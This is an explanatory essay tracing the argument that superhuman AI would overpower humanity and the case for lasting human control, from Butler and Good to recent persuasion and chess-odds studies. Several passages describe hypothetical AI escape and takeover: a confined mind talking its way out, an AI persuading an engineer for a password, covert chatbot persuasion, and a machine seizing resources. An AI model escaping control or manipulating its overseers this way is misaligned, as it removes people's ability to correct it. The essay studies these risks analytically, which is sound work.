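# The argument that superhuman AI threatens humanity because intelligence is power, and the case for locking in human control

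## What does the argument say, and where does it come from?

Humans dominate the other animals largely because they are more intelligent. The argument is that machines far more intelligent than humans would likewise come to dominate humans, so people should secure lasting authority over AI while they still can. No single text contains the whole argument. A novelist, several mathematicians, a philosopher and a blogger supplied the parts over some 150 years, often while rejecting each other's conclusions. The public dispute of late 2026 over whether people should ever hand final authority to AI has made the argument's last step more important.

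As numbered steps, the argument is this:

1. **Power premise.** A large advantage in intelligence brings a large advantage in power.
2. **Acceleration premise.** Technical progress feeds on itself and will soon carry machines far past human ability.
3. **Selection premise.** Competition among AI systems favours those that gain resources and influence at human expense.
4. **Motive premise.** Powerful AI systems would have goals that lead them to act against people.
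5. **Control conclusion.** Humans must therefore secure lasting authority over AI systems.

In this argument, intelligence is the ability to achieve goals across many kinds of task by learning, predicting and planning. Power is the ability to bring about outcomes in the world, including when others resist. If intelligence were defined as success at achieving goals, the premise that intelligence brings power would be true by definition, and the two definitions are similar enough that it is easy to make this mistake. The premise has content because intelligence as defined here covers only mental means, while bringing about outcomes also takes money, machinery, access and other people's cooperation. A brilliant prisoner, for example, has very little power. The argument assumes that a sufficiently intelligent prisoner would get out.

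Superhuman AI, or superintelligence, is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. In the usual account, it arrives through an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster, but AI could also surpass humans more gradually.

Human control means that people have both the recognised right and the practical ability to direct, correct, limit or shut down AI systems. Lock-in means fixing an arrangement, such as human control, so firmly that later generations could hardly undo it. The opposite course is handover, the deliberate transfer of final authority over society's direction from people to AI. Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value, and corrigibility is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown. Corrigibility helps overseers keep control, but a well-aligned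 system might make their control unnecessary, which poses a problem for step 5.

### How the steps fit together

If the first two premises are true, machines that could overpower people if they tried will exist fairly soon. The premises don't establish that the machines would try. A surgeon could kill any patient on the operating table, but patients still agree to surgery because of what they believe surgeons want.

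In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm report the argument that a self-improving AI could become too powerful for anyone to stop. They say only that the result could be disastrous if this happens and the machine's goals differ from ours.

The selection and motive premises have to explain why harm would follow. According to the motive premise, an individual machine ends up with goals whose pursuit hurts people, whatever its builders wanted. According to the selection premise, even if most AI systems are harmless, the few that grab resources may end up holding most of them, much as a weed takes over a garden. Either premise could supply a reason for harm without the other, so the first half of the argument has the form "1 and 2, and either 3 or 4". An objection that refutes only one of these two premises leaves the argument supported by the other.

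Defenders of the argument recognize that an AI's motives matter. When the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which statement in the case for danger he denied, the first two on the list were that intelligence can serve any goal and that a machine with no hatred of people might still have a use for their atoms. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice". This concedes less than it seems to, because most things that are not automatically nice are not trying to take anything from anyone.

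One route to harm depends on neither premise. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the basic danger is the power superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies, whether or not any AI goes rogue. On this view, even a fully obedient AI is dangerous because the people it obeys could use it to do harm. This adds to the reasons for worry but weakens the case for step 5, since human control of AI would not stop a person from using it for a massacre and may even make the massacre possible.

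Reaching the conclusion about human control requires at least two more assumptions, which most versions of the argument leave unstated. The first is that control is possible, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. The second is that control is better than the alternatives. People could decline to build such machines, hand over authority on purpose, or, in one proposed solution that Muehlhauser and Helm describe, program a machine to want what people want before it outgrows their capacity to control it. This last proposal accepts the danger but answers it with alignment, and needs human control only for a limited time. The word "lasting" in step 5 therefore adds the claim that if people need authority during a dangerous period, they should keep it afterwards.

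### Butler, Turing and Good

The earliest text in this line of argument, and the one with the harshest remedy, is Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*. Butler, later a well-known novelist, was living in New Zealand when he got hold of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about mechanisation and evolution, he published an anonymous dialogue about Darwin's theory in late 1862. The letter, signed "Cellarius", followed on 13 June 1863 in The Press, a Christchurch newspaper.

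In the letter, Butler asks what sort of creature will succeed man in the supremacy of the earth, and answers that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". He says people keep giving machines a self-regulating power that will be to them "what intellect has been to the human race". This is already the premise that intelligence is power, made by analogy. Butler also describes a selection mechanism, but it works in the opposite direction from the one that the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and others now propose. In his account, usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, so the machines that serve people best flourish. Machines gain supremacy because people come to depend on them, with more people every day spending their lives tending machinery.

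Butler expected the new masters to be kind. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and the machines would look after them because they would need human hands to feed them, repair them and build new ones. He saw that this need might end, since machines might one day reproduce on their own. He then calls for "war to the death" against every machine, and says that if someone replies that this is impossible, that only proves our servitude has begun. Parts of the letter are plainly comic (he imagines the "fertile union between two steam engines"), and it is hard to tell how much of it he meant. But the remedy he proposes is to abolish machines, and he does not consider keeping them under human control.

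Osborne, in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*, records that the letter went into Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) as the "Book of the Machines". Alan Turing, the mathematician who laid much of the groundwork for computer science, cited the novel in a 1951 lecture. Turing thought that once machine thinking had started, it would not take long to outstrip human powers. The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by conversing with each other. At some stage, therefore, "we should have to expect the machines to take control", as in *Erewhon*. Turing added a way for machines to overtake people that does not depend on people breeding them for usefulness. But he went directly from the machines' ability to take control to the expectation that they would, without explaining why they would want to.

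Wilks (2019) quotes another of Turing's remarks from the same year in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*. Turing suggested that people might keep the machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments", but said that even then we should, as a species, "feel greatly humbled". So in this passage he was troubled partly by a loss of human standing, which successful control would not repair.

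The statistician I. J. Good returned to the subject several times in a few years and usually reached a different conclusion. In a 1959 lecture, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, he described machines designing better machines until an "explosion" occurred. He thought that whether this led to utopia or to the extermination of the human race would depend on how the machines handled the problem. The important thing, in his view, was to give them "the aim of serving human beings", an approach that decades later would be called alignment.

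Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) proposed a form of control. He sketched a path from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard to one with that of a baby, and then, for a small further cost, to "the baby Newton and better". People would educate the machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger one. He wanted there eventually to be a single such oracle, under the United Nations, to stop rival machines from coming into conflict. Protecting people from the oracle itself was not part of his reasoning. He also noticed a problem that later writers often skip, which is that a selfish machine might not wish to replace itself with a better one. His solution was to let the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

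The famous version of the argument is in Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. An "intelligence explosion" would follow, and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good concluded that after the first such machine people would never have to invent anything again, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

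Quotations often stop before that proviso, as the writer James Barrat pointed out in Gizmodo, and the omission makes Good sound carefree. They also usually leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good says that the survival of man depends on building such a machine early. Without that sentence he seems to be issuing a warning, when his paper urges haste. The proviso itself makes control depend on the machine's cooperation, because people would learn how to restrain it by asking it. That works only if the machine already has the right disposition, in which case it hardly needs restraining. Good later changed his mind about the opening sentence. In quotations from Barrat's book that Roanoke College has collected, he suspects that "survival" should read "extinction", and thinks that competition will prevent people from stopping the machines.

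### Vinge, Bostrom and Urban

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) quotes Good's paragraph, including its proviso, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* and remarks that Good did not pursue its most disturbing consequences. Vinge argues that such a machine would not be humankind's "tool", any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. He expected greater-than-human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030, through computers, networks, close links between people and machines, or biology. He called the event the Singularity because existing models of the future would stop working at that point. His argument rests mainly on accelerating progress, as does the inventor Ray Kurzweil's later "law of accelerating returns".

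Vinge added an argument that attempts at control will fail. He expects bans to fail because every advance in automation offers such compelling economic and military advantages that outlawing such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first". He thinks physical confinement will fail too, and asks the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. A year of the captive's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and over some years of thinking the captive could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would also lead to escape. He expects building rules into the machine to fail as well, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it less able than an unrestricted model, so human competition would favour the more dangerous kind.

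This last point is an early version of the selection premise, but here the competitors are companies and governments choosing which machines to build, while Hendrycks's competition includes the machines themselves. The difference matters for the remedy because people who compete can in principle sign a treaty, though Vinge did not expect one to hold. He accepted that superhuman machines were coming and might destroy humanity, but he did not reach step 5, because he thought lasting control was impossible. He thought people could still set the initial conditions, and he recommended work on amplifying human intelligence alongside AI.

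Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the standard definition of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014): an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition covers performance, not consciousness, malice or speed of arrival. It also leaves the machine's goals open, and Bostrom argued separately that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But his wording already implies some power. If the domains of interest include strategy and persuasion, a superintelligence is by definition better than people at two of the main ways people get power over each other.

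The short form of the argument, that power comes with intelligence, reached a mass audience through two long essays that Tim Urban wrote for the blog Wait But Why in 2015. In a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ryan counted 22,000 social-media shares of the first part by the day the second came out, and predicted that the pair would become the go-to popular introduction to AI risk. Near the end of the first part, which Gizmodo republished, Urban writes that humans' dominance on Earth suggests a clear rule: "with intelligence comes power". He concludes that a superintelligence would be the most powerful being in the history of life, with every living thing "entirely at its whim". His only evidence for the rule is the position of humans among the animals, which the computer scientist Stuart Russell later turned into his "gorilla problem".

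Urban argues that the danger depends on a superintelligence's goals as well as its power. He ends the first essay by asking whether the new god will be a nice one, and in the second he asks who or what will control its tremendous power, and with what motivation. He answers with a story about a 15-person company that builds Turry, a machine that practises writing a friendly marketing note by hand. The staff, worried about their rivals, break their own rule and connect Turry to the internet for an hour. A month later every human being is dead, and Turry goes on to cover the Earth with stacks of notes. Turry is not evil, but it has vastly more ability to pursue the goal its makers gave it. The slogan about power leaves out this part of Urban's argument, which explains why people get hurt.

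### A correction from inside the field

In *A reply to Wait But Why on machine superintelligence*, Luke Muehlhauser (2015) goes through both of Urban's essays almost line by line. He was then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on this danger, and he generally agrees with Urban, so his disagreements are more telling than a hostile reviewer's would be.

Several of Muehlhauser's replies to Urban concern acceleration. Urban said that the world changes faster in each generation. Muehlhauser answers that this may be true of information technology but not of energy or transport, and that economists and others dispute it, though he thinks most of Urban's case does not depend on it. He also questions Urban's claim that most current models of the path to human-level AI rely on self-improvement ("They do? Says who?"). He expected human engineers to do nearly all the work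 until shortly before that level, with self-improvement taking over afterwards. Urban imagined a machine going from a four-year-old's understanding to superintelligence within hours. Muehlhauser notes that a very fast transition was a minority view among researchers, that much knowledge comes from waiting for slow things to happen in the world, and that even a one-second experiment is slow for a machine thinking at electronic speed.

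Muehlhauser also disputed Urban's claim that an AI system's motivation is whatever its programmers made it. Most AI programs of 2015, he wrote, had no goals in that sense. Apple's assistant Siri, for example, followed a long list of rules for responding to commands. He expected this to change as systems became more autonomous, because nobody can write an instruction for every situation, and a drone that has to find its own way needs a destination. He was right, and the AI agents of 2026 take on goals and plan their own steps. His remark that almost nobody was working on recursive self-improvement is now out of date, because leading laboratories openly try to automate AI research.

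Muehlhauser's most substantial addition makes the argument more pessimistic. Urban had pictured developers who get the machine working first and revise its goals for safety later. Muehlhauser suspected that most designs could not be made robustly safe, whatever their goals. He compares the task to making Microsoft Windows unhackable in three years. The only hope would be a different system designed for security from the start. If he is right, people must arrange control before the machines exist, so step 5 has a deadline. In 2017 he added a note saying that researchers disagree a good deal about this.

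### Strong and weak readings

Muehlhauser also corrected Urban on how worried the worried people were. He reported that many of them were roughly 65 to 85 per cent confident that machine superintelligence would lead to human extinction. Another researcher he mentioned put the chance of a really good outcome at about 65 per cent and thought the remaining 35 per cent was well worth a large effort to reduce. Both views start from the same premises, but the first is that extinction is likely and the second is that the risk is large enough to justify the effort.

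On the strong reading, people should expect catastrophe if superhuman AI arrives before they have secured control. On the weak reading, catastrophe may well be less likely than not, but the chance is large enough to act on. The experts in a 2013 survey that Wait But Why describes were closer to the weak reading. On average, they gave human-level AI a 52 per cent chance of a good or extremely good outcome and a 31 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad one. Writers easily slip from arguing that a terrible outcome is possible to writing as if they had shown it to be likely.

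Some invented probabilities show how the strong and weak readings differ. The power premise gets 0.9. The acceleration premise gets 0.8, assuming the first is true. The claim that selection or motive then leads to disaster unless people have control gets 0.5. Their product is 0.36, so someone can think each premise at least as likely as not, and two of them much likelier, without reaching the strong reading. A good objection to any one premise weakens that reading further. The weak reading still holds if the last figure is halved, because the risk is then 18 per cent, far more than anyone accepts from an airline. To defeat it on the premises alone, a critic has to show that the probability of at least one of them is close to zero.

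But the weak reading supports less, because whether a precaution is worth taking depends on its downsides and how much of the risk it removes, as well as on the size of the risk. The researcher with the 35 per cent figure wanted to fund hundreds of scientists, which is inexpensive and which people can stop doing if it turns out to be a mistake. Locking in human authority for all later generations is a much bigger commitment, and people could not reverse it. If machines could in time govern better than people, or if the humans in charge turned out to be tyrants, a permanent arrangement could itself do enormous harm, and a moderate risk of catastrophe would not be enough to justify it. So the strong reading is most vulnerable to objections to the premises, and the weak one to objections about the downsides of control. Vinge's objection defeats both readings. If control cannot work, it removes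 none of the risk, so the size of the danger is no reason to adopt it.

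## Does greater intelligence bring greater power?

Most of the evidence for the power premise comes from other animals. A gorilla is far stronger than a person, but gorillas now survive only where people leave them room. Russell called this the gorilla problem. Campanella recounts in *Which AI Risks Matter?* (2024) that the ancestors of today's gorillas also happened to produce the human line, around ten million years ago. Russell argues in *If We Succeed* (2022) that intelligence gives people power over other species, and that once people build systems with superhuman intelligence, they will have to keep power, forever, over things more powerful than themselves.

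The argument that greater intelligence brings greater power generalises from one case, human dominance over other animals. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, takes the danger seriously but calls the comparison "suggestive, but far from airtight", noting that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but have never controlled their fate. *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, a forum post, adds that chimpanzees live alongside lions and leopards and are fairly often killed by them. If power rose in step with intelligence, each species should dominate the less intelligent ones, but humans dominate and other species mostly don't. The post suggests that humans may have crossed some threshold, and leaves open whether another lies between people and future AI.

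### Brains or culture

Culture is the best candidate for that threshold. *Homo sapiens* is roughly 200,000 years old, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, and cities and writing came later. In *Better without AI*, which a commenter quotes under *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, the writer David Chapman argues that humans were no more powerful than chimpanzees for hundreds of thousands of years, and that the gains since the industrial revolution almost certainly did not come from better brains. He infers that innate intelligence cannot explain human power.

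Joseph Henrich makes a fuller case in *The Secret of Our Success*, which another commenter in the thread summarises. People copy one another's skills, improve them slightly and pass them on, so that after many generations a group has techniques that no member could have invented alone. Chimpanzees beat people on some measures of working memory, and at games where the best strategy is to act unpredictably. European explorers often died in places where hunter-gatherers lived well, unless locals taught them how to survive. Some isolated peoples lost the ability to make complex technology such as boats once their numbers fell too low.

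Chapman probably goes too far about early humans. They already prepared their food in ways they had to learn from each other, and their brains were about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Culture also depends on intelligence, because learning from others is a mental ability, and chimpanzees are not very good at it. So a species may well need intelligence to become powerful. But humans had very little power for most of their history and gained a great deal of it recently, while their brains stayed similar, so it is hard to tell how much power a further gain in intelligence would bring.

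Defenders of the analogy reply that AI systems can have culture too. Carlsmith agrees that the powerful human actors have been groups equipped with technology, but answers that machines can also form groups and invent things. They may even do so better than humans. Training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, while a second copy of a trained AI system can be running within minutes, with all the knowledge of the first. AI systems also don't age, and they can absorb far more text than anyone could read.

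This is a good reply to Chapman, but it only partly defends the gorilla problem. Chimpanzees barely accumulate knowledge, whereas people and AI systems would both accumulate it, at different speeds. AI systems also start from human knowledge, which people still have. One commenter doubts that a researcher in 1950, given modern code and computers, could have achieved much without the internet to train on. Carlsmith thinks it matters more that people can influence how they build AI systems and what they let them do, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

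### More intelligent in what way?

In a 2017 essay, the technology writer Kevin Kelly argued that intelligence has no single dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla by intelligence. A squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do, and a calculator is better than anyone at arithmetic. Kelly expects AI to produce many strange kinds of mind, each better than people at some things. He also thinks design always involves trade-offs, so a mind built to do everything will do each thing worse than a specialist.

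Russell agrees that a single scale of machine intelligence is an oversimplification, since a search engine remembers very well but cannot plan, while a chess program plans very well but cannot remember. But he concludes that although there will be no one moment at which AI overtakes people, by the time AI systems are general they will almost certainly be far ahead in many areas. Carlsmith argues that one thing can be better than another even when quality has many dimensions, as a mansion can be better than a shack.

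Kelly's argument therefore works against claims that require an exact ranking, but the power premise doesn't require one. A system that was better than people at research, strategy, persuasion and hacking would have an advantage in power even if squirrels were still better at finding acorns. The trade-off claim would be a stronger objection if it were true, because it implies that no single system could lead in all these fields, though a team of specialised systems still might.

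### What thinking needs besides thought

Kelly's second argument is stronger. He calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress "thinkism". Nobody can work out how cells age just by reading and thinking about the existing literature, because it doesn't contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments, and the speed of a cell's metabolism limits how fast they can go.

Yudkowsky took the opposite extreme in 2008, when he wrote that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. A reader at Understanding AI quotes this as an overstatement. Yet even Yudkowsky's claim is partly consistent with Kelly's view. Yudkowsky allowed that general relativity might not be the machine's leading hypothesis, and the machine would need more than three frames to find out which hypothesis is right.

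Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, took a position between these in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He proposed applying the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. A marginal return is the extra output from one more unit of an input when the other inputs stay the same. A farmer with one field, for example, gains little from a tenth tractor. *Marginal Returns to Intelligence*, an online simulator based on the essay, lists five things he thought would limit the gains from intelligence: slow experiments, missing data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints and the laws of physics. He wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", in a passage reproduced by Brothers Judd, but he thought it equally implausible that better-than-human intelligence would add very little.

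Faster thinking speeds up research only to a limited extent if part of the work is waiting that thought cannot shorten. If such waiting takes up a share *b* of a project's time and AI makes the rest *k* times faster, the whole project goes faster by a factor of 1 / (*b* + (1 − *b*)/*k*). With waiting at 30 per cent of the time and the rest 100 times faster, the project speeds up only 3.3 times, and even infinitely fast thinking would hardly improve on that. Amodei expected AI to deliver 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years, according to the extracts at AI for Less Suffering. That tenfold gain is possible only if at most a tenth of the present time is waiting that AI cannot shorten. He evidently assumed that a very capable AI would shorten the waiting as well, since he described it as a "virtual biologist" that does all of a biologist's work, including the experiments. A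 commenter in the forum discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* goes further and doubts that anyone can be confident there is no way to speed up or get round most of his bottlenecks.

The routes from intelligence to power differ in how much they need besides thought:

- **Technology** needs materials, factories and experiments, and often permits. It is probably the slowest route, and the one that gave humans most of their power over other animals.
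- **Strategy** needs good information and somebody to carry out the plan. It also helps less in some contests than in others. In the game of chicken, where two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses, a driver who has visibly thrown away the steering wheel beats a cleverer one who can still turn.
- **Money** needs starting capital, an account and people willing to trade, and rivals tend to copy whatever works.
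- **Hacking** needs a flaw in the target and some way to reach it. Since nearly all the work happens in software, it is the route on which thought alone goes furthest.
- **Persuasion** needs listeners, and usually their trust.

*Extreme power concentration*, another forum post, uses the sociologist Michael Mann's division of power into ideological, economic, military and political kinds, and observes that one kind is harder to convert into another than one might expect. A powerful FBI official, for example, may struggle to become rich or famous.

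*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity. Their case centres on the difference between thinking and having effects in the world. In a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes, they call intelligence a "slippery" concept and divide it into capability and power. Capability is roughly what a system can do when given a task, while power depends on what people let it access. According to a summary of the essay, they also hold that human power comes from using tools, not from raw intelligence. If so, people with good AI tools become more powerful too, and can decide how much access those tools get.

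The distinction between capability and power is sound, but it is less reassuring than it looks, because an AI system, unlike a hammer, can pick up other tools. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, a critical forum post, notes that people moved on to brain work when machines replaced muscle, and asks what brains will be for once machines do that work too. People may also give AI systems access voluntarily. *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, by dkalish, contrasts Narayanan and Kapoor's view with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which the United States and China create special economic zones free of some of the usual obstacles because each fears losing to the other. If firms and governments compete to remove the barriers between capability and power, those barriers will give less protection.

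Neither side has moved much since. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, still treats "Is artificial intelligence normal?" as the fundamental question. Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology*, discusses AI's risks using the same definition of powerful AI he wrote when discussing its benefits, a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. But the bottlenecks may slow the benefits more than the harms, because a new drug has to pass clinical trials and win doctors' trust, while someone who wants to do damage can skip those steps.

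### Chess without a rook

Chess offers a rare chance to measure how much skill can make up for a lack of resources. Engines have long been too strong for any human in an even game, so several programmers adapted the Leela Chess Zero engine to start with pieces missing. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) reports 31 slow games from November 2025 in which the engine started without a rook against strong club players and masters. The humans each had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds a move, and were offered prize money for a win or a draw. The engine won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5.

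The engine, playing without its rook, scored 22 points out of 31, or 71 per cent, with a draw counting as half a point. In the Elo rating system, a player who scores a share *s* of the points performs 400 × log₁₀(*s*/(1 − *s*)) rating points above the opposition, or about 155 points here. The humans averaged 2166, so the engine played at about 2321, the level of a strong master. It played at blitz speed on a home computer, with up to 12 games running at once. No human won with a move accuracy below 97 per cent.

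Time is also a resource. In blitz games, with three minutes each plus two seconds a move, the same engine without a rook won 39, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50. That is a performance rating of about 2909, nearly 600 points higher than in Jerusalem. Rating points can be roughly converted to pawns using the estimates published with the Jerusalem results. By those estimates, the engine would be evenly matched in slow chess with a player rated about 2600 when it lacks a knight and about 2400 when it lacks a rook, a handicap about one pawn larger. If a pawn is worth 200 points, giving the humans more time to think was worth about three pawns, or another knight.

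In early 2026 the engine played with an even larger handicap, giving up its queen in exchange for one of the opponent's knights. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a $300 prize for the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 blitz games. The engine scored over 86 per cent in roughly the first 300 games, and the organisers then gave players an extra second a move. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, finished ahead, by 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day.

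Skill can make up for a surprising amount of missing material, but only up to a point. In *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, an amateur describes beating the engine within about 40 minutes of play when it started without its knights and bishops. The engine had so few pieces that the player could check each of its possible replies. The engines' results also depend partly on preparation. According to a post in the forum thread *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, the developers tuned them against a simulated human player, so the engines are good at setting the kinds of problems that people get wrong.

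Chess may exaggerate the power of intelligence. Both sides can see the whole board, the rules never change, and an engine can easily practise millions of times. The weaker player has to keep moving and can't call for help, bring in new pieces or switch off the computer. But chess may also understate the power of intelligence, because an engine can't invent a new piece, bribe the opponent or make copies of itself to play on other boards. The amateur's experience suggests that skill matters more when there are more options, and the world offers far more options than a chessboard. The chess results therefore refute the idea that the side with more resources must win, but they don't show how large a disadvantage in resources intelligence can overcome outside chess.

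### Persuasion in the laboratory and in ordinary use

Studies of persuasion provide evidence from outside games. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which humans or AI systems tried to persuade 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the issues and done about eight hours of paid preparation. AI moved opinion 4.6 points further than the debaters did, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers.

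In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to AI or to canvassers from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and AI by about 21 pence.

The AI systems won by writing more and faster, not through any special insight into people. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held AI to human length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had by then received extra coaching. Its checkable claims also fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the experiments, the number of checkable claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. Among people who answered again five to ten months later,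 AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

All these participants had agreed to sit down and talk, but Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 people to use a custom chatbot, gave them four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly assigned them to three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot covertly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them finished with a single openly persuasive conversation.

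Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, although a broader index of attitudes showed a small effect. The single open conversation moved support by 21 points. The covert effect was smaller partly because the chatbot raised the topic in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of the group never encountered it, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But even people who did encounter it moved much less than those who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is easy to ignore. Users also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

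This comes close to measuring the gap between capability and power. In a separate test, the models behind the chatbot were very persuasive about basic income when people sat down to discuss it, but in ordinary use they did not have people's attention. Velez and colleagues note that their result could overstate or understate the chatbot's influence. They chose an issue on which opinions move easily, which should have helped the chatbot, but they also gave it restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion, and a determined company might do more. Even a 1-point shift could decide a close election.

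For the power premise, however, average opinion may be the wrong measure. An AI system trying to escape its restrictions might need to convince only one engineer who has the right password, talks to it all day and has good reasons to listen.

### Must people lose what AI gains?

Even if AI systems become very powerful, people won't necessarily become less so. The simple argument that they will is that AI will gain power, that one side's power is another's loss, and that people will therefore lose out. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales shows that this argument uses "power" in two senses. The first step uses power-to, the capacity to do things. A researcher who cures cancer gains this kind of power, and so do the patients. The second step uses power-over, the ability to get others to do what they otherwise wouldn't, and when someone holds that power illegitimately,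 someone else always loses.

The argument can be repaired, but how much it must then assume depends on what people are supposed to lose. Bales distinguishes three kinds of loss. Domination is being under illegitimate power, and on some accounts it exists even if nobody ever uses that power. If AI systems ran the economy and the armed forces and could ignore human interests at will, people would plausibly be dominated in this sense, however well they lived. Incapacitation is losing the ability to build a decent life, and disenfranchisement is humanity's loss of influence over where civilisation goes. These two require further assumptions, and Bales thinks they become plausible mainly if AI systems have goals so broad in time and scale that more resources would always help achieve them.

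Even for a machine with such goals, ruling people might not be worthwhile. A machine that is too weak can't do it, and one that is strong enough may neither benefit from human labour nor be threatened by human anger. The case for subjugation is strongest in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two, but even there trade might work better, since force invites retaliation from people and any AI systems still on their side. A machine above the zone could still harm people without ruling them, by taking the land, energy and materials they live on, much as people clear a forest without wanting anything from the gorillas in it.

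Bales concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment follow only if AI becomes extremely powerful, and that the arguments for expecting this are still speculative. He also describes a hard-to-classify outcome where humanity keeps the Earth and flourishes there, while AI systems take the rest of the galaxy and build a civilisation in which people have no say. People would lose nothing they now possess, and whether they would lose power depends on whether they have a claim to the galaxy.

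## Is progress accelerating, and could it carry machines far beyond people?

Intelligence can give AI systems power over people only if the systems become much more intelligent than people. According to the acceleration premise, they soon will, because each technical advance speeds up later ones. The premise claims both that progress is accelerating and that it will carry machines far beyond people, and either claim could be true without the other. Steady progress would also take machines past people eventually. Accelerating progress could still stop before machines got that far.

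### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil made the best-known case for accelerating progress in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001). He treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution, in which each stage produces better tools for the next, so the process speeds up. The first steps of life took billions of years, early humans developed over millions, and the World Wide Web appeared in less than ten. These milestones are weak evidence on their own, because people remember recent steps in more detail than remote ones and so count more of them. Kurzweil estimated that the overall rate of progress was doubling every decade, and that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. Doubling every decade gives only about 15,000, so he presumably assumed that the doublings would speed up too.

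The essay contains a small mathematical model. Let *W* be the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and *V* the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys. Kurzweil assumes that *V* is proportional to *W*, since better knowledge makes better computers, and that new knowledge arrives at a rate proportional to *V*, since engineers use computers to design computers. Knowledge then grows at a rate proportional to itself, or d*W*/d*t* = *kW*, so it grows exponentially, like money earning compound interest.

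Kurzweil then adds *N*, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially. The equation becomes d*W*/d*t* = *kNW*, so the growth rate of knowledge, *kN*, itself grows exponentially. He calls this double exponential growth. The solution he prints, an exponential of *t*², is weaker because its growth rate rises only linearly, but this is an algebra slip, and his equations do imply double exponential growth. The feedback between knowledge and computers produces only ordinary exponential growth. The extra acceleration comes from the growth of *N*, which Kurzweil assumes rather than explains, and spending on computing can't outgrow the rest of the economy forever.

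Kurzweil also plotted the computing speed per dollar of 49 calculators and computers from the twentieth century. He found that it had doubled every three years until 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2000. He estimated the capacity of a human brain at 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and predicted from the curve that supercomputers would reach this by 2010 and that $1,000 would buy it around 2023.

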